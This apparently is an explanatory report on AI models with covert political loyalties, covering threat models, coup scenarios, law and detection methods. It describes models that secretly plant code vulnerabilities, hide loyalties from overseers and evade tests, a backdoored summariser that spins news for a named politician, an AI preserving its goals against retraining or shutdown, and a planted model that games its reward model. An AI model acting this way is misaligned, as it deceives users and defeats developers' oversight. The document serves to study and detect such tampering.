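*AI Integrity* opens with a fictional story set in 2028. Chinese intelligence has tampered with an American model that many companies use to write software. The model adds subtle security weaknesses to American systems, which the Chinese government uses to break into banks, military networks and infrastructure. The tampering is discovered nine months later. Nobody can tell which software written in those months is safe, so businesses and government agencies have to rewrite it.

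The story assumes that AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. This assumption has some basis, since Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code said AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. The story also shows how a foreign power could gain leverage even if the weaknesses did not exist, because a government that believed its software might contain them would have to be more careful in a dispute with that power.

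A model that secretly favours one government could give it leverage over another without anyone breaking into computer systems. Suppose Sarovia's fisheries ministry uses a model from a neighbouring country while the two countries negotiate over fishing rights. The model could describe the neighbour's claims as well established and Sarovia's as novel, and do so only during the negotiations. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's tests suggest that Chinese narratives can reach Europeans through products built on Chinese models. However, a political slant in a model's answers is weak evidence that the model would sabotage software, and a government that treats it as proof may ban useful products for no good reason.

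### Harm to the leader the model favours

When someone finds that a chatbot secretly favours Renck, most people will assume that she arranged it, but she may know nothing about it. An admirer at the company may have done it, or the bias may have come from unbalanced training text. An enemy could also make the chatbot favour her in an obvious way and wait for a journalist to notice. Her denial would sound the same in every case, and she couldn't prove it without the company's records.

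The February 2025 instruction to Grok that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism is a mild example. There is no public evidence that either man asked for it, but news coverage named both.

Secretly promoting a foreign leader could cause a diplomatic dispute. If Sarovia's foreign ministry discovered that its model favoured Pavel Hald, the neighbouring president, it might expel his ambassador before anyone had established who was responsible. Similarly, if a chatbot encouraged an attack that helped Renck, she would face suspicion even if the attack horrified her.

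| Harm | What the model needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted public record | Many users, text only | Slants observed, lasting damage argued |
| Unequal help | A sign of which side the user is on | Uneven refusals observed, secret version argued |
| Encouragement of violence | A private conversation | Produced in a laboratory |
| Biased official advice | Internal documents and officials' trust | Unplanned bias towards a boss shown in an experiment, secret version argued |
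| Foreign leverage | A role in another country's software or offices | Political slant observed, sabotage argued |
| Harm to the leader | Nothing, since the harm comes from discovery | Mild example in Grok, serious cases argued |

### Who might do this, and why?

Banerjee and Aarne describe four possible attackers. Their profiles cover every kind of secret tampering with AI, including attempts to make a rival's model less capable.

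| Attacker | Motive | Means | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Military and political advantage, spying, sabotage | Large budgets, skilled hackers, recruited employees | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Insider | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign service, personal grievance | Lawful access and knowledge of the company's systems | Criminal prosecution |
| AI system with goals its developers did not intend | Preserving those goals in later models | Whatever access it has as a research tool | Retraining or shutdown |
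| Terrorist organisation | Political aims, damage to an army | Small budgets and moderate skill | Prosecution or military action |

They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, because these have strong motives, plenty of money and a record of sabotaging industrial and nuclear facilities. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to try, but think terrorists are less likely to succeed. They leave out criminals who only want money, because ransomware and theft make more money for less work.

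Banerjee and Aarne pay special attention to executives because a chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would investigate. They compare the danger with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the frauds at Enron and Theranos, where power was concentrated and accountability was weak. They add that junior engineers could also tamper with a model, since they work directly on the training data and attract less notice than executives.

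*AI Integrity* addresses the American government, which affects its ranking. When the aim is to promote a leader, the people with the most to gain are often in her own country, and might include party officials, a company owner who wants her favour, or an admirer with system access. A government with legal power over a company can order it to make the change and forbid anyone to mention it, so it doesn't need hackers. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers changes that are either secret or unauthorised, so a secret change made on the chief executive's orders still counts. Most of the penalties in the table would not apply if the government gave the order, because the police who might investigate work for that government.

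They also observe that news networks and social media companies already enforce political lines, so the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred even without AI. But a newspaper owner needs editors and reporters who agree or obey, and some of them resign or talk to competitors. A model doesn't do either of these things, and the argument about seizing power starts from the same difference.

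### Could secret loyalties help a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made that argument in *AI-enabled coups* in April 2025, and the 2026 work on secret loyalties builds on it. Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can take or keep power alone. Rulers need soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people can refuse. Governments have fallen, for example, when troops would not fire on crowds. But a plotter doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Small forces have carried out successful coups while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. This strengthens the argument, because AI would have to replace only the people whose refusal would stop the coup.

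The argument also depends on a forecast that AI systems will be able to replace the people who enforce a leader's orders. A model can draft an order to occupy a television station, but people or machines have to carry it out. Armies are using AI for more tasks, and autonomous weapons could eventually provide the force. It is uncertain how soon this might happen and whether soldiers would remain in control of the weapons. The argument concerns systems much more capable than today's.

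A coup that relied on AI systems would also require someone able to make them secretly loyal. Researchers have made models with narrow secret loyalties, but a coup would probably require a broad one, and they disagree about how much harder that would be. Models already contain information about the world's leaders and their goals, so some researchers expect a broad loyalty to need little extra training. Others reply that a model with this information might still not pursue a president's goals consistently in unfamiliar situations. No published experiment settles the question.

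The loyalty then has to spread to other models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, describes how this might happen. An AI company hands nearly all of its research and development to AI. A secretly loyal model interferes with that work so that later models share its loyalty, and eventually all the company's most powerful systems do. Those systems then take power for whoever they are loyal to. This scenario depends heavily on the company handing over the work, because people who still checked each new model could stop the loyalty from spreading. The author believes that such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research.

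There is some evidence for parts of this chain. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites experiments in which hidden behaviours survived later safety training, and others in which traits passed from one model to another through training data. But these were separate experiments, and they don't show that one attacker could combine the two. The attempt could also fail because later training weakens the loyalty, or because the model learns something the attacker didn't intend, such as a general sympathy for authoritarian governments that testers would notice.

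People may not discover a model's secret loyalty in time to prevent harm. In January 2026, a Forethought author thought that tests that examine only a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty. Later that year, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reported that researchers could already build loyalties that evade such tests. Those loyalties were narrow and in small models, however, and an AI company's own auditors can also examine training records.

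Finally, for a coup to succeed, the loyal systems must overcome other companies' models, which would probably not share the loyalty, as well as armies, courts and foreign governments. These could stop a coup if they remained roughly as strong as the plotters. The argument is much more persuasive if one company gets so far ahead that nobody else has comparable systems to check its models or resist them. Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, considers such a lead more likely than not, but this is a forecast, and several companies are now close together.

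If we treat the claim about human cooperation as settled, five uncertain premises remain. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. That chance falls to 3% if each premise has a 50% chance, and rises to 59% if each has a 90% chance. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and small disagreements about each premise lead to very different conclusions.

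This calculation can also make the danger look too small, because the premises are linked. Rapid progress that let AI run a company's research would probably also put that company ahead and make its models harder to check, so someone who thinks such progress likely should find several of the premises more plausible at once. *AI-enabled coups* also considers another route besides secret loyalty, in which a small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems.

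### Three conditions for a catastrophe

In May 2026, Banerjee named three conditions that must all hold at once for secret loyalties to become technically capable of catastrophic harm.

The first condition is that the principal can train a loyal model, one that understands the principal's goals and pursues them as intended in new situations. Banerjee thinks this condition is met or nearly met, because models understand such goals well enough and the loyalties researchers have trained so far did not affect the models' other behaviour. Those loyalties were narrow, so his confidence about broad ones goes beyond the experimental evidence.

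The second is concealment. The model must be able to hide its loyalty from its developer and other legitimate overseers. He is least sure about this one. Human spies can plan silently and meet their handlers in private, whereas developers can read much of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and can deny it any private channel. These precautions may fail against much more capable systems.

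The third is capability and access. A model must be able to substantially advance the principal's goals, and somebody must have deployed it where it can do so. Banerjee names three abilities and thinks any one of them might be enough.

- Automated AI research, which would let a loyal model pass its loyalty on to its successors. He expects this first and worries about it most.
- Superhuman persuasion, which would let a model convince its overseers that it has no secret loyalty. He calls this speculative.
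- Control of robots or other physical systems, which would give the principal force. He thinks this may take a long time.

The persuasion experiments make the second ability look a little less speculative, but persuading a security team to dismiss evidence in its own logs is much harder than changing somebody's view on transport policy for a few months.

By Banerjee's conditions, current models could have a narrow loyalty but probably could not use it to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne similarly think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they expect this may change soon. But armies and software companies already let models work on sensitive tasks, and this access is growing faster than the evidence that the models are reliable. Banerjee's conditions also cover only catastrophes. A chatbot can do smaller harms without automating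 anything, such as helping one side's volunteers a little less or encouraging one violent man.

Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. A plotter with access might also wait. If an attack would be worth much more after AI has taken over AI research, they have little reason to risk prison for a smaller gain now. Finding no plots today would therefore be only weak evidence that people won't attempt one later.

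### Is the slower damage the greater harm today?

Other people who study political bias in chatbots worry about harm that doesn't depend on these future abilities. Waight and colleagues' study of state media and the Oversight Board's study of refusals both examine harm to public information that is already happening, mostly without anyone plotting it. On this view, researchers who concentrate on coups risk neglecting the millions of people who get worse information about their own government every day.

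Banerjee and Aarne call a broad ideological bias the least worrying form of hostile tampering, because it appears whenever someone asks about politics, and evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly. But they acknowledge that finding a bias does not remove it. Developers struggle to trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of words, and further training may suppress the obvious signs while subtler ones remain. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a government that tests for bias may start a political fight over the tests. Several organisations have measured the slant of Chinese models, for example, but it persists because the state wants it.

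Detecting secret promotion also depends on someone looking for it. Many people test chatbots on American and Chinese politics, but there may be nobody testing them on the politics of a small country with its own language. Waight and colleagues expect a government's own text to influence chatbots most in such countries.

The best reply from those who worry about coups is that the slower damage can be undone. Developers can retrain a model, newspapers can publish corrections, and readers can consult other sources. A group that seized power with loyal AI systems might keep it permanently, so even a small chance of that can justify a lot of work now. Forethought also argues for starting early because good defences take time to develop and test.

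The choice between these views affects what companies and governments should fund. Recording every change to a model and restricting who can make one would help to stop a plotter, but would do little about bias that came from unbalanced web text. Comparing a model's answers about many leaders in many languages would reveal that bias, but could miss a loyalty that rarely shows. The two dangers can also make each other worse. If Sarovia's newspapers, ministries and courts all consulted the same model, fewer people would have the independent information they need to notice preparations for a coup, even if the model's bias was accidental.

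## When does promoting a government count as misuse?

Misuse here means that someone with control over a model uses it to wrong the people who rely on it. A company can misuse a model it owns, just as a hacker or a user can misuse one, and the company may break no law in doing so. The amount of harm or bias doesn't determine whether a model has been misused, because an accidental slant can do as much harm as a deliberate one, and a chatbot openly labelled as a political party's may be more biased than either.

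### The argument in four premises

1. People who consult a general assistant take its answers as not serving a party that nobody has told them about.
2. Someone who covertly promotes a government or leader deliberately breaks that expectation.
3. People cannot discount a bias they do not know of.
4. One model repeats the bias to millions of people.

If these premises are true, covert promotion is misuse even when the leader is admirable, because none of them depends on what she is like. A doctor who takes secret payments for prescribing a drug wrongs his patients even if the drug is right for them.

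The claim about what people expect matters most. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, relied on a similar claim in July 2026, when it proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their AI systems. SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* quotes the agency as writing that customers can reasonably expect such systems to aim for truth and accuracy. Companies encourage this expectation by marketing their products as solving problems "in furtherance of users' given objectives", a phrase from the FTC quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*.

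Companies may well dispute this account of what they have promised, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's post *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). Some users also assume that every chatbot has an agenda. But the premise is weaker than the FTC's position. It requires users to expect only that nobody is secretly using the answers to help a third party, not that the answers are accurate or balanced. A user who suspects all chatbots equally still does not know that this one favours President Renck.

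People cannot discount a bias they don't know about, but the experiments with warnings suggest that knowing about it may not help them discount it either. The stronger objection to secrecy is that it also takes away choices that disclosure would leave open, such as using another chatbot.

Deceiving even one person is wrong, and deceiving more people is more serious. A canvasser who poses as a neutral pollster wrongs the voter he is talking to. If a million Sarovians ask a chatbot about the postponed elections, and a planted bias removes the court ruling from a tenth of the answers, one person's decision gives 100,000 people an incomplete account.

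Two computer scientists, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), raised an early version of this concern in *Spinning Language Models*. They warned of "propaganda-as-a-service", in which someone could make biased models to order. Their models wrote, summarised and translated text normally unless the input contained a chosen name, in which case the output leaned towards a chosen point of view. One of their examples is a summariser that puts a positive spin on any article about a certain politician.

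This works because a news article has many acceptable summaries, and a biased model can produce one that suits its maker. The altered models scored 20–30% higher on the maker's hidden objective while largely keeping their scores on standard measures of quality. The method did not need existing text that praised the politician, so it could work for someone new to politics. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define propaganda as biased speech that may be true or false, so an accurate summary can still be propaganda. They call the person who installs the bias an adversary and assume that he does wrong, and the four premises give a reason for that assumption.

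### Three objections

Covert promotion is misuse because its purpose is hidden, not because it departs from some neutral point, much as a judge who takes bribes differs from one who merely has opinions. Some object that no model is neutral, so covert promotion only does on purpose what every developer does anyway. Fisher and colleagues hold that complete neutrality is impossible, and the law firm ZwillGen makes a related complaint about the FTC's proposal in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), arguing that the agency misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Both may be right, but the case against covert promotion doesn't require a neutral model.

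The objection does expose a grey area. Developers make many deliberate choices that have political effects, such as whether to begin an account of a president with the economy or the courts. A company that applies one such rule to all presidents, for reasons it would be willing to publish, is not promoting any of them, even if the rule happens to suit Renck. But if an employee proposes the same rule because it suits Renck, and hides that reason, he is covertly promoting her.

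Another objection is that a state may set rules for its own public services, which the argument allows. Someone who asks the pensions ministry's chatbot about a new pension law expects the ministry's account, just as she would at the counter. But that authority does not extend to the general assistants that citizens use for everything else, where they have no reason to expect the government's view. China's content rules do cover general assistants. The rules are public, but many people abroad who use products built on Chinese models have never heard of them.

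The hardest objection is that some causes are good enough to justify the deception. Suppose Sarovia had become a dictatorship. A chatbot that openly supported the democratic opposition would be blocked within a day, but one that secretly nudged people towards the opposition might help end the regime. Most people would feel some sympathy for whoever built the second chatbot.

There are three problems with this defence. First, everyone who plants a bias believes in the cause, including Renck's admirer, so an exception for good causes would excuse nearly everybody. Second, it leaves the choice of good causes to a few employees whom no voter can remove. OpenAI's *Our Approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for not training models to obey only the instructions that the company considers good for society, which would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Third, the builder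 usually has an honest alternative. A chatbot that accurately describes the dictator's record to people who see only state news helps his opponents without deceiving its users.

The reply supports a very strong presumption against covert promotion, but it does not prove that covert promotion is never justified. People have defended lying to save lives, and one can invent a case in which only a secretly biased chatbot would prevent a massacre. A person who claims an exception should expect to answer for the deception when it becomes public.

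### Five hard cases

Two questions decide most cases: did somebody choose the favour, and could the people relying on the answers reasonably know about it?

**A party's labelled campaign chatbot** is clearly not misuse, because somebody chose whom it would favour and everyone can see who made that choice. The label has to stay with the answers, though. If the party supplied the same chatbot to a local news site to answer readers' questions under the newspaper's name, that would be covert promotion. A label can also conceal a narrower loyalty. If Renck's party were choosing its next leader and its chatbot secretly favoured one candidate, members would be deceived despite the party's label.

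**A ministry's service chatbot** may explain government policy and decline to discuss anything else, but using it to campaign is misuse. It can tell someone "Your pension rises by 4% in March", but adding "Thanks to President Renck" turns the message into an advertisement that taxpayers did not agree to fund. A useful test is whether a clerk at the ministry's counter would be allowed to do the same. A chatbot that gives worse help to people who seem to support the opposition fails that test, whatever its wording.

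**A national model that must by law take one position on a border** is a harder case. Suppose that Sarovia and its neighbour both claim a valley, and that Sarovian law requires every chatbot to call it Sarovian. Online map services already show some disputed borders differently in different countries, and few people call this propaganda. Sarovians can know about the law because it is public, but a farmer in Brazil who uses the model cannot be expected to have read it. The answer would be acceptable if it added that Sarovian law requires this description and that the neighbour disputes it. Without that notice, a company that sells the model abroad passes on a government's claim to people who take it for the model's best account of the facts. This is close to covert promotion, even though the government never hid its demand.

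**A developer that quietly steers users away from an extremist** has the most sympathetic motive of the five. It can openly refuse to write recruitment material for a politician who calls for violence, as long as it would refuse any other politician who did the same. It can also describe his record accurately, which may well put people off. The misuse begins if it hides his lawful policies, exaggerates his offences or gives his supporters worse help without telling users. This favours all his rivals, and once it comes out it will support his claims that the companies are biased against him. It helps to compare how the model treats him with how it treats other politicians who behave similarly. A rule that names only him is probably aimed at the person and not at his conduct.

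**A company that adjusts its chatbot's answers under government pressure** is promoting the government covertly, even if it does so reluctantly. Suppose an official calls to say that the company's licence is due for renewal, and the company softens the chatbot's answers about Renck. The pressure shifts some of the blame to the government, but users are still deceived. The company could instead publish the demand. If the law forbids that, it could have the chatbot refuse questions about Renck, which users would at least notice.

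### European rules

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban does not cover all promotion of a government, because it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

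A planted bias is plainly a deceptive technique, but the ban's other conditions are harder to meet. If a chatbot moved a group of voters by a few points, nobody could say which of them had voted differently because of it, and a vote for Renck is not obviously a significant harm to anyone. The ban applies much more clearly to the laboratory models that encouraged extremists to act than to a chatbot that leaves out a court ruling.

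The Act also treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A party that openly builds a campaign chatbot therefore takes on the duties, while someone who secretly biases a general assistant has not declared any such purpose. Regulators might still argue that the real purpose counts, but they would first have to discover it. Other provisions require providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but do not require them to disclose whose interests it serves.

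The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, which have applied in full since 10 October 2025, come closer to addressing the problem. Political advertising includes messages published by any means for a political actor, and messages designed to influence an election or a law. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor, and a notice with further details such as the amounts spent. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before an election.

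A party that paid a company to praise its leader inside ordinary chatbot answers would very probably be advertising without a label. The case of Renck's admirer at the company is less clear, because nobody paid him and the rules mainly cover messages that someone provides either for payment, through in-house work or as part of a campaign. The rules exempt official information from public authorities unless its purpose is to influence an election or similar vote, which is roughly the distinction drawn above between a ministry's information and its advertisements. How far the rules apply to a chatbot's answers is uncertain.

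### American rules

The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles: they must be truthful when users want facts, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompted them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order therefore permits a disclosed slant but forbids a hidden one, which is much the same distinction that the four premises support.

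The order's examples concern diversity policies, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Its wording would also cover a model that secretly favoured a president. But the officials who would judge a vendor's compliance work for the president, so they have the least reason to pursue a bias in his favour.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, turned the order into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. That exemption covers many of the uses in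 which a hidden loyalty would do the most damage.

Every vendor has to provide its usage policy, user guides, a way for users to send complaints, and the summary documents that developers publish about their models. Agencies may also request system prompts, the vendor's own bias tests, a list of training carried out abroad, and information about changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That last item would reveal a slant that Beijing or Colorado had required, but not one that Washington had asked for. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance on other grounds, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

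The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers chatbots that the public uses. The agency's two commissioners both voted to publish it on 1 July. They argue that a company may break the existing ban on deceptive business practices if it steers a system towards goals that users didn't request and wouldn't expect. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits don't count, although a company may not mislead people about how often they happen. Complying with a state law is no excuse under the proposal, which uses Colorado's AI law as its main example.

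A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, the disclosure has to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible", and it must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users would expect. By this standard, a small note that a chatbot follows Sarovian law would probably be inadequate disclosure for its answers on the valley.

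The proposal goes further than the argument about covert promotion, because the FTC's examples of steering, according to the same article, include avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure. Some of the models that refused to write flyers about foreign rulers in the Oversight Board's tests may have been doing one of these things without promoting anybody. However, SAN reports that the FTC thinks users do not expect a chatbot to produce speech that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, and that it does not plan to stop companies from blocking help with cyberattacks. A developer could rely on this if its model refused to write an extremist's incitement to violence, but not if the model quietly misrepresented the extremist's tax policy.

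Critics disagree about what the proposal would do. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads it as a rule about what companies claim for their models, not what the models write, so a company may give its chatbot any politics it likes if it does not claim or imply otherwise. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, also sees a weak point in the legal theory. In the earlier *International Harvester* case, the commission refused to treat silence alone as deception, because almost any product could then be deceptive. The FTC now has to argue that selling a chatbot implies a promise of unbiased answers, and a court may not agree.

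Others object to giving the government this power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would decide which views count as truthful. The digital rights group EFF has urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and calls the earlier executive order an attempt to "strong-arm AI companies" into adopting the administration's ideology. If EFF is right, the American rules against hidden agendas are an example of the fifth hard case. The risk comes from letting an administration choose which hidden agendas to act against, not from the principle of disclosure, and the FTC's examples so far mostly concern progressive agendas. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the agency has not said when it might adopt a final version of the proposal.

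### What developers have promised

Some companies have written their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, begins its list of red lines with human safety and human rights. It also commits the company not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI's *Sharing the Latest Model Spec* lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as a principle. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

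The most specific promise is in *Our Approach to the Model Spec*, where OpenAI says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise" objectivity. The promise does not bind a business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models. It also covers only system messages, so fine-tuning a model to favour a government would break the broader rule against steering users but not this promise.

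Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under its honesty standards, Claude "doesn't pursue hidden agendas". The constitution treats attempts to "concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways" as a separate danger and directs Claude to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning resembles the argument about coups, in which a plotter needs many people to cooperate and some refuse. The constitution's tests for legitimate power include whether people exercise it openly or through concealment. Businesses may adjust some of Claude's defaults, including its even-handedness on politics, so a developer could build a labelled party chatbot on Claude. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

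A written policy will not stop an insider who ignores it, as when somebody changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 in breach of xAI's own policy. Published promises may matter more in court. If Moriarty's reading is right, the FTC's case is strongest where a company has made an explicit claim, such as promising its users no hidden agenda.

### Which cases the rules settle

| Case | By the argument above | Under the rules |
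|---|---|---|
| Labelled campaign chatbot | Acceptable while the label stays with the answers | Mostly settled in the EU, which requires a label and a named sponsor |
| Ministry's service chatbot | Misuse if it campaigns | Partly settled: the EU exempts official information, and US agencies must buy nonpartisan models |
| National model with a prescribed border | Close to misuse if users are not told | Unsettled, though the FTC's proposal would require a prominent notice in the US |
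| Quiet steering away from an extremist | Misuse if it is secret and aimed at one lawful politician | Unsettled: the FTC's proposal would cover it, and the EU's ban needs significant harm |
| Answers changed under government pressure | Misuse, for which the government shares the blame | Unsettled, and hardest to enforce where the government applying the pressure also enforces the rules |

The easy case, in which an employee secretly trains a general assistant to favour Renck, is not clearly settled either. No rule now in force in the EU or the United States explicitly covers it. American regulators would not have to wait for the FTC's new policy statement, which would only explain how the agency interprets existing law. They would have to show that the company misled its customers, but an employee who acted alone would have misled the company too. They would also need evidence that someone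 introduced the bias deliberately. PYMNTS points out that chatbots already give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test for whether a mistake is deliberate.

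## Can hidden favouritism be detected?

Before a regulator can ask who made a chatbot favour President Renck, somebody has to show that it favours her. Anyone who can use the chatbot can test this by asking it the same questions about her and comparable leaders. Detection is harder for a tester who doesn't know which leader to suspect. Researchers have studied this harder case by planting hidden behaviours in models and checking whether auditors could find them. They have also compared the internals of different models and searched training data for planted examples.

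### Testing with matched controls

The tester begins by choosing the leaders to compare. Pavel Hald is a good control for Renck because their records are so similar. If his record were much better than hers, a fair model would seem hostile to her, and if it were much worse, a fair model would seem loyal. The controls should also have been written about roughly as much as Renck, since a model tends to give vaguer answers about obscure politicians. Using several controls reduces the effect of any single odd case. The tester should write down the list before seeing any answers, or she could keep swapping controls until she got the result she expected.

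Each prompt about Renck then needs a matching prompt about a control. "Has Oda Renck been a good president?" becomes the same question about Hald. The test also includes tasks such as summaries and draft speeches, because favouritism may show up there and not in a direct verdict. For a summary, the tester can invent a news article about a minister's resignation and change only the president's name, so that any difference in the answers comes from the name. The tester starts a new conversation for every prompt, and sends matching prompts close together and in random order because a company can change its system prompt from one day to the next.

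She then repeats the prompts in several languages, including both presidents' own. If Renck does better than Hald in Sarovian but worse in Hald's national language, that looks like the general pattern Waight and colleagues found, in which models' answers are more favourable to a government in its national language. If Renck does better in both languages and in English, the favouritism seems specific to her.

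Raters who know whom an answer describes may let their own politics affect the rating, so the tester translates all the answers into one language, replaces names and places with neutral labels, and shuffles them. Two raters then separately judge each answer by a rule the tester wrote in advance, such as whether it would improve an undecided reader's opinion of the leader or, more concretely, whether it mentions the court ruling. Blinding is never perfect, since a rater who has heard of the motorway to the coast will guess who built it. A language model can rate the answers faster, but it may have its own slant, so people should check a sample of its ratings.

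The Oversight Board's study of refusals and the FavScore survey of world leaders each used only some of these steps to compare leaders or governments.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester writes 200 prompts about Renck and gives each a twin, with 50 twins for each of four controls. The raters judge 124 of the answers about Renck favourable, or 62%, and 96 of the answers about the controls, or 48%. The gap is 14 percentage points. A *z-score* measures how large that gap is compared with the gaps that chance alone would usually produce. Of all 400 answers, 55% were favourable, so the calculation is:

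z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.14 / 0.050 ≈ 2.8

If the model treated Renck and the controls alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear about once in 200 such tests. The 95% interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 4 to 24 points. If Renck were the only leader tested, this would be fairly strong evidence of favouritism, although the size of the favouritism would still be very uncertain.

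But suppose the tester ran the same test on 20 leaders, and Renck's gap was the largest. Researchers usually accept a result when its z-score is above 1.96, which happens by chance in 5% of tests. In 20 independent tests of a perfectly fair model, there is a 64% chance that at least one leader's score will be above 1.96. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which requires a z-score of about 3.0, so Renck's 2.8 is too low.

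The tester should therefore repeat the test on Renck alone, with new prompts. Because she is now testing one leader named in advance, the required z-score drops back to 1.96. She should expect a smaller gap this time, because the largest of 20 results is probably partly due to luck. If the true gap is 8 points, she will need about 600 prompts on each side to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

A result below 3.0 doesn't rule out favouritism either. With 200 prompts a side, a real gap of 14 points would reach 3.0 only about 40% of the time. The table gives the number of prompts needed to raise that chance to 80%.

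| Leaders tested | z-score required | Prompts needed on each side for a real 14-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | About 195 |
| 20 | 3.02 | About 370 |
| 197 | 3.66 | About 500 |
| 2,000 | 4.21 | About 635 |

All these figures depend on each answer being separate evidence, but real prompts often overlap. If the 200 prompts are 40 questions in five wordings each, and answers to different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as about 67 separate prompts. Renck's z-score then falls to 1.6. Pairing the prompts can instead raise the z-score. The tester may count only the pairs in which the raters judged the two answers differently. If Renck had the better answer in 40 such pairs and the control in 12, the z-score would be 28 / √52, or about 3.9, with the same totals of 124 and 96. The tester has to choose her calculation before she sees the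 answers, so that she can't pick whichever one gives the more exciting result.

### Team audits of models with a planted objective

Matched controls work best when the tester already suspects that a model favours a particular leader and has an idea of where the favouritism might appear. Researchers study how auditors manage without this information by training a model to have a hidden objective and giving it to people who don't know the objective.

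*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human raters and makes some systematic mistakes. The audited model's hidden objective was to get high scores by exploiting those mistakes. It added film recommendations and needless decimal places to its answers, and put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Each habit could seem harmless, so the auditors had to work out their shared purpose. Three of the four teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). An auditor looking for covert promotion has a similar problem, because an omitted court ruling and a warmly worded summary mean little until someone connects them to Renck.

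People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have used AI agents instead. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that replayed the audit with tools for chatting with the model, inspecting its internals and searching its training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick with an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents needed both the training data search and the tools for inspecting internals to succeed. The researchers had also used this audit while developing the agent, so it may do worse on a new one.

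Researchers gave a second agent the easier task of writing a test for a behaviour they had specified. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The two tasks differ too much to compare 88% directly with 13%, but the results suggest that having a specific suspicion helps an auditor considerably.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the planted model so that others could study it, and reported the results in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Several ways of questioning the copy did not uncover its objective, including two that had yielded some information from the original. The researchers did find an internal pattern that became active when the copy exploited one of the reward model's mistakes. They ran no team audit, so they do not know whether an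 auditor would have understood what the pattern meant.

### AuditBench

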